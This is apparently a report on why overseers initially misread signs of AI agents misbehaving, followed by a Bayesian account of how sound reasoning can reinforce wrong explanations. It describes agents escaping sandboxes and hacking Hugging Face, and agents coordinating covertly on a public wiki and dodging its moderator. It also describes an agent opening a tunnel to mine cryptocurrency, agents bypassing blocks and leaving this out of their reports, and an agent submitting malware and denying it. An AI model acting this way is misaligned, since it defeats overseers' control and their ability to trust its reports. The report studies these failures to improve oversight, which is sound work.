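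The investigators had so much data that they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and they tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. The investigators could not rule out that the analysis agents had deceived them. The figures for the board's size are more reliable. The investigators took 100 messages at random, looked for the agents that had written them, and concluded that their transcripts covered the sources of well over 95% of the board's activity.

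We learn almost nothing from the inquiry about how OpenAI's staff judged the warnings. The June 27 alert fell within the agreed dates, but none of the seven agreed questions covered what employees had thought or done, and OpenAI's own investigation was out of scope. Jackson and Ford (2026) called the limits of the inquiry "terrifying" in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*. OpenAI's report is the one that covers the events before the attack and the days after it (Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026), so the fullest account of the missed warnings comes from OpenAI itself.

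### July 17 to 20: from possible victim to culprit

Hugging Face announced on July 16 that it had been attacked and blamed an "autonomous AI agent system", according to The Decoder. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

Any large customer might have done the same, but OpenAI had recently found a break-in on a server used by agents whose task was to hack software, and an announcement about an autonomous AI attacker gave it a reason to check those agents. OpenAI doesn't say whether anyone suggested checking them. If nobody did, the most natural explanation is that staff didn't consider that their own agents might attack another company. They may equally have thought of criminals first because criminals attack companies far more often, or the people who wrote to Hugging Face may never have heard about the break-in.

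The date of the first contact between OpenAI and Hugging Face is somewhat uncertain. The Decoder, citing Reuters and Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf, reports that the companies did not communicate until around July 20. OpenAI's first message may have been a routine inquiry that never reached Wolf.

An alert about a different attack led OpenAI to the truth about the Hugging Face breach. On July 19, agents running another unreleased model were breaking into OpenAI's own infrastructure, partly with material that earlier agents had left behind. A monitoring tool raised the alert at 12:03 UTC. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later, by which time agents had read 956 stored secrets, such as keys and passwords. OpenAI says it initially had no indication of a link to Hugging Face.

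The link to the Hugging Face breach emerged on July 20. Responders found Hugging Face credentials among the files that the agents had stored on an outside account, and they contacted the company so that it could replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them in responding to the breach, and had also found the address of OpenAI's package server and the same outside account. Because the same credentials had turned up in both investigations, nobody had to estimate what the agents were capable of to make the connection. Without the July 19 alert, Hugging Face might eventually have traced the attack from the server's address, but OpenAI would have considered itself a bystander for longer.

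### Was an outdated picture of the agents to blame?

Several of OpenAI's statements suggest that its picture of its models' capabilities was out of date. OpenAI writes that it designed its sandbox controls according to its "understanding of the threat at the time". It advises organizations to stop assuming that sophisticated hacking requires "continuous human direction" or is limited by what an individual human attacker can do. It also wants to "recalibrate" its incident response for a new level of model capabilities. WIRED concluded that OpenAI seemed to have underestimated its own models, and found this perplexing because the company had spent years warning about rapid progress in AI.

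These statements are weaker evidence than they look. The one about the threat concerns how engineers built the sandbox, not how responders read an alert. The advice about human direction is for other organizations, and OpenAI doesn't say that its own staff assumed human direction. The company also wrote these statements after the breach, when it had an interest in presenting the agents' abilities as new. WIRED noted that long-established security and isolation measures might have prevented the attack, and a company can adopt those whatever its view of AI.

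Stuckey's remark comes closer because it concerns what investigators believed on the day. But he made it while explaining that they did not know about the agents' messages. Even investigators who understood AI agents very well could have reached the same wrong thesis if nobody had told them about the board.

The decision to resume testing on July 7 is probably the best evidence that the responders had an outdated picture of the agents' capabilities. Closing the known gaps is enough only if agents are unlikely to find new ones soon, and these agents had just broken in through a flaw that nobody had known about. If the responders understood that, they either doubted that the agents could do it again or thought the consequences would be tolerable, and both beliefs depend on what the agents could do. If the responders blamed someone else for the break-in, the decision is only weak evidence of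 how they viewed the agents.

The responders on June 27 had just watched agents communicate and move around a network, so they could not have believed that agents were unable to do either. An outdated picture could still have misled them if they accepted that the agents had these abilities but kept believing that the sandbox would hold, as Galileo's opponent accepted that the moon had mountains but kept believing it was a perfect sphere. This is plausible, but the record neither supports nor contradicts it.

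### Messages that did not reach the decision-makers

There is firmer evidence of a communication failure. OpenAI states outright that the leaders in charge of incident response did not know about the board, which explains the July 7 decision at least as well as an outdated picture of the agents' capabilities does. A leader who heard only that someone had exploited a flaw in the package server would fix the flaw and carry on. Knowing that agents were exchanging methods would have suggested that hundreds of them could soon exploit the next flaw one agent found.

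This explanation works less well for late May and June 27, when staff saw the behavior firsthand. It also doesn't explain why they didn't pass it on. WIRED asked OpenAI about this and got no specific answer. Perhaps the staff thought the board was unimportant. If so, they stayed silent because they had misjudged the agents.

Staff may also have lacked clear instructions. OpenAI says agents can behave in ways that don't fit neatly into its usual safety or security categories, and it is now defining which behaviors staff must escalate, which teams must respond and who may stop a test. The behaviors on its list include unauthorized coordination between agents. If no such rule existed in June, a responder could have understood what the agents were doing and still not known whom to call. OpenAI has since told its teams to pause an activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a serious alert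 is false.

### Cheating as an everyday problem

Reward hacking was familiar to OpenAI's staff. OpenAI calls it a long-standing problem that takes constant effort, and says it has patched the vast majority of the hacks it has observed. Most cheating consists of finding answers on public websites or in old versions of files. Sometimes developers want a model to take a shortcut, which makes it hard to tell which shortcuts count as cheating. People who deal with such cases every week will expect the next one to be minor, and they will usually be right.

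ExploitGym strengthened this expectation. Because it was a hacking test, a network scan can seem like part of the test, but that doesn't explain the message board, since the agents were supposed to be working separately. In July, staff also responded as they usually would to a reward hack, by finding the gap, patching it and resuming.

This overlaps with having an outdated picture of the agents' capabilities. A responder who classes the agents' behavior as cheating adopts expectations formed from earlier, weaker agents, including how far a cheating agent is likely to go. The distinction still matters in practice, because current test results might correct wrong beliefs about capabilities but would probably change little if staff knew what the agents could do and had stopped minding.

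The claim that the responders classified the events this way is an inference. OpenAI discusses reward hacking at length as the reason for the agents' behavior, but never gives it as the reason for the staff's response.

### Pressure to keep testing

The New York Times reported on September 29, 2026, that two OpenAI employees had warned top executives months before the breach. Marcus (2026) reproduced the opening of the story in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*. The reporters had seen messages in which the employees worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. The employees, who spoke anonymously, said the company added no security measures in response.

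OpenAI's own account of its research runs shows that the employees were right about the monitoring. They had warned about a gap in oversight rather than a particular anomaly. Executives who rejected the warning were accepting a risk, whatever they believed about the agents, and leaving the gap open made staff more likely to miss later signs of trouble altogether.

Marcus sees a greedy company that made a bad choice. Haste would explain why tests resumed within days of an administrator-level break-in, and perhaps why on-call staff were reluctant to stop a test in June. But nothing in the reported exchange connects the executives' reply to either decision. The model that did most of the damage was never meant for release, so a release date could have put direct pressure on only part of the testing. Haste also doesn't explain why OpenAI approached Hugging Face as a possible victim on July 17,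 when checking its own agents would not have delayed any product.

OpenAI wrote in its technical report that, with hindsight, some of the early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in the accompanying post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, it wrote that they "should have". Only the second wording is an admission that someone fell short, since staff who made a reasonable judgment from what they knew could still have missed a chance to respond earlier. When WIRED asked why staff had not reported the message board, a spokesperson repeated the weaker wording. The company had reason to choose its words carefully, since attorneys general from 15 states had asked it to preserve evidence and Alabama's had issued a subpoena. But different people may have drafted the two documents, and neither wording identifies the mistake.

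## What did people first blame in other AI incidents?

OpenAI has not published its responders' first theory of the break-in on its package server. The team that trained an AI agent called ROME did publish its first theory, which mistook the agent's activity for an ordinary security problem. In two incidents in 2026, a wiki moderator deleted agents' messages as if they were spam, and an agent's search for a missing file ended up involving campus security. The record doesn't include what the people in these two incidents were thinking, so their first explanations can only be guessed from what they did.

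### ROME: a suspected intruder on the training servers

*Let It Flow* (2025) is a technical report on ROME, a model that writes code and uses software tools over many steps. The team trained it by reinforcement learning in sandboxes. One morning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of violations from the training servers. Some were attempts to reach machines on the internal network, and some of the traffic looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team "initially treated this as a conventional security incident," such as badly configured controls on outgoing traffic or a break-in by an outsider.

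The engineer with 300 unexplained connections considered much the same two explanations, a faulty setting and a human intruder. Both were sensible, since criminals who break into cloud servers often use them for mining, and few people in 2025 would have expected a coding agent to start mining without being asked. The team calls the behavior "unanticipated", but doesn't say whether someone suggested the agent was responsible and was overruled, or whether nobody raised the possibility.

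The violations then recurred at irregular intervals across multiple training runs. A faulty setting usually causes the same traffic every time the same software runs, so the irregular timing was evidence against that explanation. It was much weaker evidence against an intruder, who can come and go. The cause became clear when the firewall's timestamps were compared with the training records. The suspicious traffic consistently coincided with particular episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code, and the logs of those episodes showed the agent starting the steps that caused it. Without being asked to in any task, the agent had opened a reverse SSH tunnel, a connection made from inside a network that lets an outside computer send commands back in, and had mined cryptocurrency on processors meant for training.

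The more often the agent was using tools, the less the matching times prove. If it used tools half the time, the probability that ten unrelated alerts would all occur during tool use is about 0.1% (0.5^10). If it used tools 90% of the time, the probability is about 35%. The team reports neither how much of the time the agent used tools nor how many alerts there were. Timing also can't show whether the agent set out to mine or installed an infected software package, since the mining would begin during tool use in both cases. The logs are better evidence, but the team describes them without quoting them.

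The theory that the controls were badly configured may also have been partly true, because the tunnel could work only if the network let the traffic out. If the team had found a loose rule, tightened it and stopped investigating, they would have missed the agent's role and had no reason to change the training. Once they blamed the agent, they built tests designed to elicit unsafe actions from agents and prepared examples of safe behavior for further training.

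The team's account is only two paragraphs long. It doesn't give dates, the number of affected runs, or the time between the first alert and the correct explanation. Training apparently continued in the meantime, since the violations recurred across runs. The team analyzed the logs of its whole dataset but presents three categories of risk instead of totals. It calls the tunneling and mining "instrumental side effects" of training, which is puzzling because an instrumental action serves some goal, and the team says the tasks required neither. Still, people rarely write down their own mistaken first explanations, and this is the best-documented case of an AI team blaming a fault or an intruder for what its agent had done.

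### Spam on a dormant wiki

DseWiki is a 25-year-old German-language wiki for software developers, on a site run by Helmut Leitner of Graz, Austria. According to collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, the wiki had received only 20 edits in a decade by the time OpenAI's agents found it in May 2026. The agents were doing timed research tasks and were allowed to read the web but not write to it. They got around that restriction and began posting lists of links on the wiki on May 24.

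Willison (2026) reports in *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* that a moderator noticed the posts on June 2 and started removing them. On June 16 the agents began messaging each other openly, and they made about 13,000 edits over the next week. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Wie OpenAIs Agenten ein Grazer Wiki übernahmen* that the moderator spent every evening deleting pages by hand. At the peak, the moderator deleted about 100 pages a day while about 400 new ones appeared.

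Both Willison and Business Today (2026) call the early posts spam. Neither quotes the moderator, so the word may be theirs, but the moderator responded as someone dealing with spam would.

On June 2, spam was the best guess. Open wikis have attracted it for decades. *CSS-Discuss Wiki Spam* (Willison, 2004) described a rise in posts on a volunteer-maintained wiki that were meant to influence search engines. Lists of links on a neglected site that anyone can edit are what spammers leave behind, and OpenAI had not yet disclosed any breakout by its agents. An up-to-date picture of AI capabilities would hardly have helped the moderator, who could have known that agents were able to do this and still have thought spam far more likely, because spammers visit old wikis all the time.

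The spam explanation fit much less well after June 16. Spammers target strangers or search engines, but these posts were addressed to other posters and contained answers to timed questions, some with limits as short as 13 seconds. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that about half of the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI. When an agent noticed that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, it warned the others and made a backup page whose name began with "ZZZ". A spammer's program might repost deleted pages, but a spammer would have little reason to make it explain the deletions to anyone.

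The moderator may have had good reasons to keep blaming spam even then. Anyone can register as "OpenAIResearcher", and a person deleting 100 pages in an evening probably doesn't read them. The label was also partly right. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Agenten*, quotes Reuters as describing the agents' activity on public websites as in some ways "closer to spam" than to hacking. Deleting the pages made sense whoever had written them. The correct explanation would mainly have given the moderator a reason to contact OpenAI. Leitner began requiring a password for edits on September 4, the day the story broke, which would have kept out ordinary spammers in June as well.

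The overseers, as this report uses the term, were OpenAI's staff, not the moderator, who had no responsibility for the company's agents. Internet addresses linked to OpenAI first visited the wiki on June 21, and the agents' edits stopped abruptly the next day. Thirty-three such addresses visited on June 26. A day later, OpenAI's on-call staff advised that the ExploitGym test did not need to stop. If the visitors were employees who understood what they were looking at, somebody at the company already knew that agents had built a message board on a public website. The on-call staff may not have known, since the agents on the wiki were probably a separate group from those in the test and working on different tasks. OpenAI later confirmed the incident but, as Nolan notes, did not say when it had learned of it.

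The moderator of a German wiki had been deleting AI agents' posts since June 2, so The Next Web's *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* is wrong to state that nobody noticed until late August. Outsiders do seem to have needed that long to recognize who was writing the posts. The researchers who recognized it had gone looking for AI agents on the public internet after the Hugging Face breach. They asked an AI model, Kimi K3, what kinds of software an agent could write to with only read access, and its suggestions included early wikis. The moderator had seen far more of the activity as it happened, but the researchers started with the right hypothesis and were looking for evidence of it.

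### A missing file and campus security

An agent can cause a false alarm about a person while its own misbehavior goes unrecognized. *Agent Meltdowns* (Jha, Triedman and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident that occurred while the researchers were preparing a study of how agents respond to ordinary errors. They asked an agent running on GPT-5.2 to open a text file on a researcher's website, but the file did not exist. The agent wrote a program to guess other addresses on the site and searched the web until a search engine temporarily blocked it. It then found the researcher's account on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and downloaded and read every text file there.

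One of the files was a published AI safety test that included requests for instructions on making a biological weapon. The agent's actions got the OpenAI account it was using flagged and blocked, and a report went to the person who paid the bills. The incident escalated to the university's administration and campus security.

Jha and colleagues don't say whom any of these people thought responsible. The obvious suspicion would have been that someone at the university was asking about biological weapons, because an account normally belongs to a person and text sent to a model normally reflects what that person wants. That suspicion would rest on an outdated assumption, since an agent can now collect thousands of words that its user has never seen. This is a guess, though, and the responders might have suspected a stolen password, or have known about the experiment and followed a procedure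 that requires a report in every case.

The study's results are a reason to be careful about blaming a technical fault, one of the most common benign explanations. The researchers ran agents 2,000 times with simulated errors such as missing files and denied permissions. In 65% of the runs, an agent did something rated as a medium or severe problem, such as searching places unrelated to its task or getting around access controls. The same grading of 406 successful runs without errors found one medium problem and two minor ones. An AI did most of the grading, though human experts agreed with 96.5% of the labels they checked.

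A fault can set off an agent's misbehavior, so both explanations can be true at once. If the engineer in the invented case discovers that the package installer really was misconfigured, the agent may still have responded to the failed installation by searching the network for another way to get its packages. The engineer can't rely on the agent to mention this, because 41% of the medium and severe actions that agents completed did not appear in their final reports.

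In a smaller trial with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, an agent tried and failed to reach a data file that had never existed. It worked out that the network was blocking certain sites, recorded the block and stopped, but a setting designed to keep it working until it reached its goal made it continue. It then got around the block and saved working instructions for doing so in a memory that later agents would read. Its final answer mentioned the workaround but not the saved instructions.

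How an agent reacts to a fault also depends on the model and the scaffold. Five of the 13 kinds of misbehavior, including searching the web beyond the task and getting around remote access limits, became more common with each more capable GPT model tested, though the researchers caution that they had too few runs to establish a general law. Over 120 runs with a missing web page, GPT-5 produced 83 cases of excessive web searching in one scaffold and none in another. Someone used to seeing a missing page cause nothing worse than an error message may therefore be surprised by what happens after the model or scaffold changes.

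### The UK AI Security Institute: reading the logs first

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. The models had internet access to download tools, and AISI had switched off the developers' filters against misuse. On the morning of July 28, a security monitor flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from.

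According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the team running the test began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found that it had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project on GitHub. AISI declared a security incident, and within an hour of the alert had ended all the runs and isolated the machines involved. A full review found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5.

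AISI doesn't say what anyone thought the traffic was before they looked at the logs, and possibly nobody had time to guess. The agents were allowed online and their task was to hack, so staff could have dismissed a connection through Tor as part of the exercise, much as OpenAI's staff may have dismissed the network scan on June 27.

AISI's staff looked at the agent's activity first, whereas the ROME team did so only after its first explanations had failed. Reading the logs early takes little effort and probably helped, but other differences may have mattered as much. Tor is a more specific clue than a burst of mixed firewall alerts, and a fake contribution to someone else's software is hard to explain innocently. OpenAI also disclosed the Hugging Face breach that month, so the staff may have had a recent example in mind.

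An outdated assumption did contribute to the incident, but before the alert. AISI had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable for earlier models and admits that "we did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". It also had no monitoring designed to watch the exercise as it ran. The agents' unsanctioned activity began on July 25, three days before anyone noticed. AISI therefore missed the early signs, but there is no evidence that it explained any away.

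AISI also found that, in several runs, its own misconfigured prompt had led the agent to believe, wrongly, that it could not solve the task without going beyond its limits. But agents had also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions, so AISI concluded that the fault could not fully explain the behavior. Anyone who finds a faulty setting that seems to explain an anomaly can make the same check if they have comparable runs without the fault.

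The outsiders whom the agent targeted did not need to know it was an AI, because they could reject malicious code whoever wrote it. The agent posed as several people. When a GitHub user warned publicly that its code contained malware, the agent denied this and planned a supportive review from a second account, according to a diagram in AISI's technical paper that Willison reproduced. A human reviewer rejected the code anyway.

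### Comparing the cases

The table separates what people reported from what is inferred here.

| Case | First explanation | Capability assumption behind it | What overturned it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | Faulty network controls or an outside intruder | Not recorded. Inferred: the agent would not do this unprompted | Repeated alerts, matching times and the agent's logs | Not recorded |
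| DseWiki | Inferred: spam | Not recorded, and perhaps none | A search by researchers who suspected AI agents | About 12 weeks, from June 2 to late August |
| University account | Not recorded | Not recorded | Not recorded | Not recorded |
| AISI | Not recorded | Not recorded for the alert. When designing the test: open internet access was an acceptable risk | The agent's logs | Review began within minutes of the alert, three days after the activity started |

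Only the ROME team reported its own first explanation, and none of the four cases includes a statement of what people assumed the AI could do when they interpreted the alert. The cases show that people can mistake an agent's actions for a fault, an intruder or spam, but they offer little direct evidence that outdated beliefs about AI were the reason.

These cases are not a representative sample. An incident can appear in the table only if someone discovered that an agent was involved and then made it public. If a company still blames an intruder for something its agent did, nobody can count that mistake. Anomalies that really were faults are missing too, because few people write publicly about a network problem they diagnosed correctly. Readers therefore can't use the table to estimate how often first explanations are wrong.

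What becomes public also depends on where people look. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes how volunteers found more affected websites once they knew about the wiki. Within days the count had passed 20. The volunteers were searching for traces of OpenAI's agents, so they could easily have missed similar activity by another company's agents. AISI is now rechecking its past evaluations, and Anthropic has reviewed its own old test runs. Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026) reports that the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, also searched its sites for agents and announced in October that it had found some it believed to be OpenAI's. The foundation said that their traffic might have contributed to a partial outage in May.

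## How can sound reasoning strengthen a wrong explanation?

A person can reason correctly from every alert and still become surer of a wrong explanation as more alerts come in. This can happen when the person hasn't considered the true cause, or has considered it but is wrong about what it would look like. An outdated picture of AI capabilities can lead to either mistake.

Bayes' rule is the standard account of how evidence should change a belief. It is easiest to use with odds, which compare two probabilities. If a fault is nine times as probable as an intruder, the odds are 9 to 1. To update the odds, multiply them by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is under one explanation than under the other:

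odds after the evidence = odds before × (likelihood under explanation 1 ÷ likelihood under explanation 2)

Evidence strengthens an explanation when it is more likely under that explanation than under the alternative, and weakens that explanation when the reverse is true, as Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014) set out in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*. An explanation can therefore gain support from evidence that was very unlikely under it, as long as the evidence was even less likely under the alternative.

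### Three alerts on one server

Suppose an engineer knows that something is wrong with a training server. The engineer thinks there is a 90% chance of a network fault and a 10% chance of a human intruder, and assigns zero probability to deliberate action by the AI agent. A monitoring tool checks for suspicious traffic once an hour, and three checks in a row raise an alert. The probability that a check raises an alert is 0.05 under a fault, 0.01 under an intruder and 0.5 under deliberate agent action. For any given cause, one alert doesn't make the next more or less likely.

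Multiplying each starting probability by its likelihood once for each of the three alerts gives 0.9 × 0.05³ = 0.0001125 for the fault and 0.1 × 0.01³ = 0.0000001 for the intruder. The fault's new probability is its share of the total, which rises from 90% to 97.8% after the first alert, 99.6% after the second and 99.9% after the third.

Every step of this reasoning is correct. The alerts were five times as likely under a fault as under an intruder. They were ten times as likely under agent action as under a fault, but that explanation started with a probability of zero, and zero multiplied by any number is still zero. The statisticians Gelman and Shalizi (2010) write in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* that for this kind of reasoner the truth must be "always already partially believed before it can become known."

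Now suppose the engineer starts with 89.9% on a fault, 10% on an intruder and 0.1% on agent action. The probability of agent action rises to about 1% after the first alert, 10% after the second and 53% after the third. A fourth would raise it to 92%. An initial probability of one in a thousand was enough for three alerts to make agent action the most likely explanation.

### Getting the likelihood wrong

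In another version of the example, the 0.1% stays the same and the likelihood changes. The engineer now admits that the agent might be responsible, but thinks it is too weak to search a network methodically and so would almost never produce traffic this purposeful. The engineer therefore gives each alert a likelihood of 0.005 if the agent is responsible, when the true figure is 0.5.

After each alert, the engineer should multiply the odds that the agent, rather than a fault, was the cause by ten, but divides them by ten instead. The odds are therefore wrong by a factor of 100 after one alert, 10,000 after two and a million after three. The engineer considered the right explanation and updated on every alert, yet became more confident that the agent was not to blame.

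This is the main way an outdated assumption about capabilities can turn a warning sign into reassurance. It is also harder to fix than a low starting probability. If the engineer had started with odds a million times too low but known the right likelihoods, six more alerts would have offset the error, whereas with the wrong likelihood, six more alerts make the error a trillion times larger.

An error much smaller than a hundredfold in a likelihood still does plenty of harm. METR's figures for software tasks imply that an agent's odds of completing a fixed task grow about 7.4-fold in a year. If the odds of an alert under agent action grew at the same rate, a year-old picture would put the likelihood at about 0.12 instead of 0.5. The alerts would still be evidence against the fault, but so weak that the probability of agent action would reach only 1.5%. A likelihood of 0.005 would correspond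 to a picture more than two and a half years old. The comparison is rough, because the alert also depends on whether agents try to search networks, which METR's time horizons don't measure.

| What the engineer assumes about agent action | Fault after three alerts | Agent action after three alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible | 99.9% | 0% |
| 0.1% at the start, likelihood 0.5 (correct) | 47% | 53% |
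| 0.1% at the start, likelihood 0.12 (a year old) | 98.4% | 1.5% |
| 0.1% at the start, likelihood 0.005 | 99.9% | 0.0001% |

These results depend heavily on the alerts being independent, and real alerts often aren't. A faulty setting that causes an alert at two o'clock will probably cause another at three. If a fault that has produced one alert has a 90% chance of producing each of the next two, the probability of all three under a fault is about 4%. Even with the correct likelihood for agent action, the probability of agent action is then only 0.3%, and the engineer is right to keep blaming the fault. Repetition is stronger evidence when the alerts are of different kinds or come at irregular times, as they did in the ROME case.

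### Certainty about the least bad explanation

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, studied what happens when evidence keeps arriving but none of the available hypotheses is true. He proved that, under certain conditions, a person's beliefs end up confined to the hypotheses closest to the truth, however far from it they are. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006) later proved a more general version in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*.

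The "closest" hypothesis is the one with the smallest distance from the truth, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of log(true probability ÷ probability under the hypothesis) over the observations that actually occur. According to Gelman and Shalizi, after n observations the probability of a hypothesis at distance d is approximately proportional to its starting probability times e^(−n(d − d*)), where d* is the smallest distance on the list. The probability of every hypothesis farther away than d* therefore shrinks exponentially, and the closest hypothesis ends up with nearly all the probability.

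Suppose the agent is searching the network, so that alerts occur in half of all hours, and the engineer considers only a fault and an intruder. The distance is about 0.83 for the fault and 1.61 for the intruder, so the odds of a fault against an intruder grow about 2.2-fold per hour on average, counting the hours without alerts, and about 150-million-fold in a day. During that day the engineer sees about 12 alerts, when a fault would have led them to expect about one. They become certain of a fault only because the intruder theory fits the alerts even worse.

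Beliefs don't always settle as evidence accumulates, either. Someone tossing a fair coin might consider only two possibilities, that it lands heads a quarter of the time or three quarters of the time. Both are equally wrong. After 100 tosses, a gap of ten between heads and tails is ordinary, yet it gives odds of 59,049 to 1 in favor of one of them. Later tosses can keep reversing which one is favored, without end. Similarly, an engineer with two equally poor explanations could be almost sure of a fault one week and an intruder the next.

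The harm this does depends on what the person needs to know. Gelman and Shalizi note that the effect on the quantity of interest can range from none to profound. If disconnecting the server were the right response to both a fault and an agent, blaming the wrong one would matter little that night. The danger is greatest when two explanations predict similar alerts but require opposite responses.

### Beliefs that shield other beliefs

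In probability theory, "explaining away" is a term associated with the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It means that when two causes can produce the same effect, learning that one is present makes the other less probable. Suppose that on any night there is a 10% chance that the package installer is misconfigured and an independent 1% chance that the agent is probing the network. Either will certainly set off an alert. When an alert arrives, the probability of probing rises from 1% to about 9%. If the engineer then finds that the installer is misconfigured, that probability falls back to 1%. This is sound reasoning, unlike explaining away in the everyday sense, which means wrongly dismissing a warning sign.

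Finding the fault lowers the probability of probing to its value before the alert, not to zero. It falls that far only if the fault and probing are unrelated. In the study by Jha and colleagues, agents behaved badly in 65% of the runs that contained a simulated error. If a misconfigured installer made probing that likely, the alert would raise the probability of probing to 68%, and finding the fault would lower it only to 65%.

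Similar reasoning can protect a belief that matters to someone from almost any evidence. Gershman (2018) notes in *How to never be wrong* that a central belief leads to a prediction only with the help of auxiliary hypotheses, the supporting assumptions that connect it to observations. For example, "the agent can't leave its sandbox" implies a night without alerts only if the monitor works properly. If an alert arrives, at least one of these two beliefs must be false, but the alert alone doesn't show which.

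Gershman uses a formula from the philosopher Michael Strevens to divide the blame. If h is the central belief, a the auxiliary hypothesis and d the evidence that rules out both being true, then

P(h given d) = P(h) × (1 − P(a given h)) ÷ (1 − P(a given h) × P(h))

If an engineer is 95% sure that the sandbox holds and 99% sure that the monitor is accurate, one alert cuts confidence in the sandbox to 16%. If the engineer is only 70% sure of the monitor, the same alert lowers confidence in the sandbox only to 85%, while confidence in the monitor drops to 10%. A second alert then changes nothing, because anyone who still believes the sandbox holds has already concluded that the monitor is broken.

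That last result depends on the assumption that a broken monitor would certainly produce the alerts. If it produced them only sometimes, each new alert would weaken the belief in the sandbox a little further. Gershman argues that people tend to think in terms of a few causes with near-certain effects. In one experiment he describes, four-year-olds who saw a cause work only some of the time inferred that something hidden was blocking it.

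Blaming an auxiliary hypothesis is sometimes right. In the 1840s, Uranus was not moving as Newton's theory predicted. Urbain Le Verrier and John Couch Adams kept the theory, dropped the assumption that astronomers knew all the planets, and calculated where another one must be. Astronomers found Neptune there. Le Verrier later explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit by proposing another undiscovered planet, Vulcan. Several astronomers reported seeing it, and Le Verrier died believing in it, but it doesn't exist. Einstein's theory of gravity later accounted for Mercury's orbit.

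Independent checks, not Le Verrier's method, distinguished the two cases. James Chadwick used such a check in the 1920s, when two laboratories disagreed about whether certain experiments produced flashes of light on a screen. He showed that one laboratory's assistants reported flashes at the same rate even when no particles could have caused them. An engineer who blames the monitor could similarly test it on a machine with no agent. If the alerts stop, the monitor was probably not the problem.

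People seem to account for auxiliary hypotheses at least partly as probability theory requires. Gershman reports an experiment in which players chose between two mines to find gold. Some were told that a bandit sometimes swapped a mine's contents for rocks. Finding rocks therefore revealed less about the mine than finding gold did, and these players learned more from gold. Others were told that a tycoon sometimes put gold in, and they learned more from rocks. Players were too optimistic overall. Overseers who know their monitor mainly for its false alarms are like the players told about the bandit, and it makes sense for them to learn more from nights without alerts than from alerts. They go wrong if the monitor has improved or the agents have changed.

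### The same alert, opposite conclusions

Two overseers can disagree more after reading the same alert, even if both reason soundly. Jern and colleagues illustrate this with two people who glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones. Both see that white is winning. One thinks Smith is playing white and concludes that Smith is the better player, while the other thinks Jones is playing white and concludes that Jones is better.

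The same evidence can move two sound reasoners' beliefs in opposite directions only if they disagree about how likely that evidence is under each hypothesis. For that, they must hold different beliefs about some other factor that affects what the evidence means. A 1991 study discussed by Jern and colleagues is close to the overseer's situation. Supporters and opponents of nuclear power read the same descriptions of a real breakdown that was safely contained. The supporters became more certain that nuclear power was safe, and the opponents became more certain that it was unsafe. Jern and colleagues suggest that supporters expected breakdowns and looked at whether the safeguards held, while opponents thought a safe plant would not break down at all. Two engineers could disagree in the same way about an agent that tried to leave its sandbox and failed.

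In their own experiment, 417 people judged which of two classes of disease a patient had. They saw a chart showing how common four diseases were, followed by two conflicting test results. For one group, one test pointed to a common disease in the class they already favored and the other pointed to a rare disease. The best conclusion was that the test pointing to the rare disease was wrong and their first judgment was right. When the researchers also asked which test was more likely to be accurate, 43% of this group became more certain, compared with 22% of a control group whose results did not distinguish between the diseases. Without that question, the most common response in the group was to become less certain. People tended to shift in the mathematically correct direction, but many did not.

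This can excuse only so much disagreement. Dorst points out in *Rational Polarization* that under standard Bayesian assumptions, a person's present opinion must equal their best estimate of their future rational opinion. Before the first check, the engineer with two explanations is 90% sure of a fault. An alert would raise this to 97.8% and a quiet hour would lower it to 89.6%. Weighted by how likely each is, these average exactly 90%. By these assumptions, engineers who notice that both alerts and silence make them surer of a fault have made a mistake. Dorst rejects the assumptions and argues that predictable polarization can be rational.

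### Checking whether any explanation fits

Bayes' rule only compares the listed explanations with one another, so its result doesn't show whether all of them are poor. To find that out, a person has to calculate how likely the evidence was under the whole model, a kind of predictive check that the statistician George Box championed. In the engineer's case, that probability is 0.9 × 0.05³ + 0.1 × 0.01³, or about 1 in 8,900. The fault explanation contributes 99.9% of that total, so the engineer is 99.9% sure of a fault, even though by their own assumptions the evidence should almost never have occurred.

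Gelman and Shalizi recommend testing the model again after updating it on the evidence, by simulating new data from it and comparing them with the real data. Before the first alert, the engineer's model gave the next check a 4.6% chance of raising an alert. After three alerts, that chance is still only 5.0%. The engineer has become much surer of the fault but hardly any better at predicting alerts, so the misfit will keep growing if the alerts continue. Statisticians disagree about whether tests of the updated model are sensitive enough, since it was fitted to the same data.

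Gelman's work on American elections gives an example of such a check. His team first assumed that richer people's greater tendency to vote Republican was equally strong in every state. Graphs of the data against the model showed that it wasn't, and the team learned that the gap between rich and poor voters was much larger in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. They found this by looking for a place where their model failed, not by comparing the probabilities of two rival models. Similarly, physicists knew by 1900 that Newtonian physics had problems, partly because of Mercury's orbit, although they had nothing to replace it with.

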